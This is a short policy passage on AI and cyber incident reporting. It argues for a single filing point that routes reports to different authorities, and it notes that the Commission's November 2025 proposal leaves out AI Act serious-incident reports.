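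The objections to a single system mostly concern who reads a report, not where someone files it. A hospital could submit one form based on the OECD's criteria, and the receiving office could send the personal data questions to one authority and the technical details to another. The Commission's November 2025 proposal includes a single entry point for several kinds of cyber and data-breach reports, but not for reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. To limit the damage from a leak, the shared record could hold only a summary until the developer had fixed the flaw or, for a weakness like prompt injection, until users had some way to contain it.
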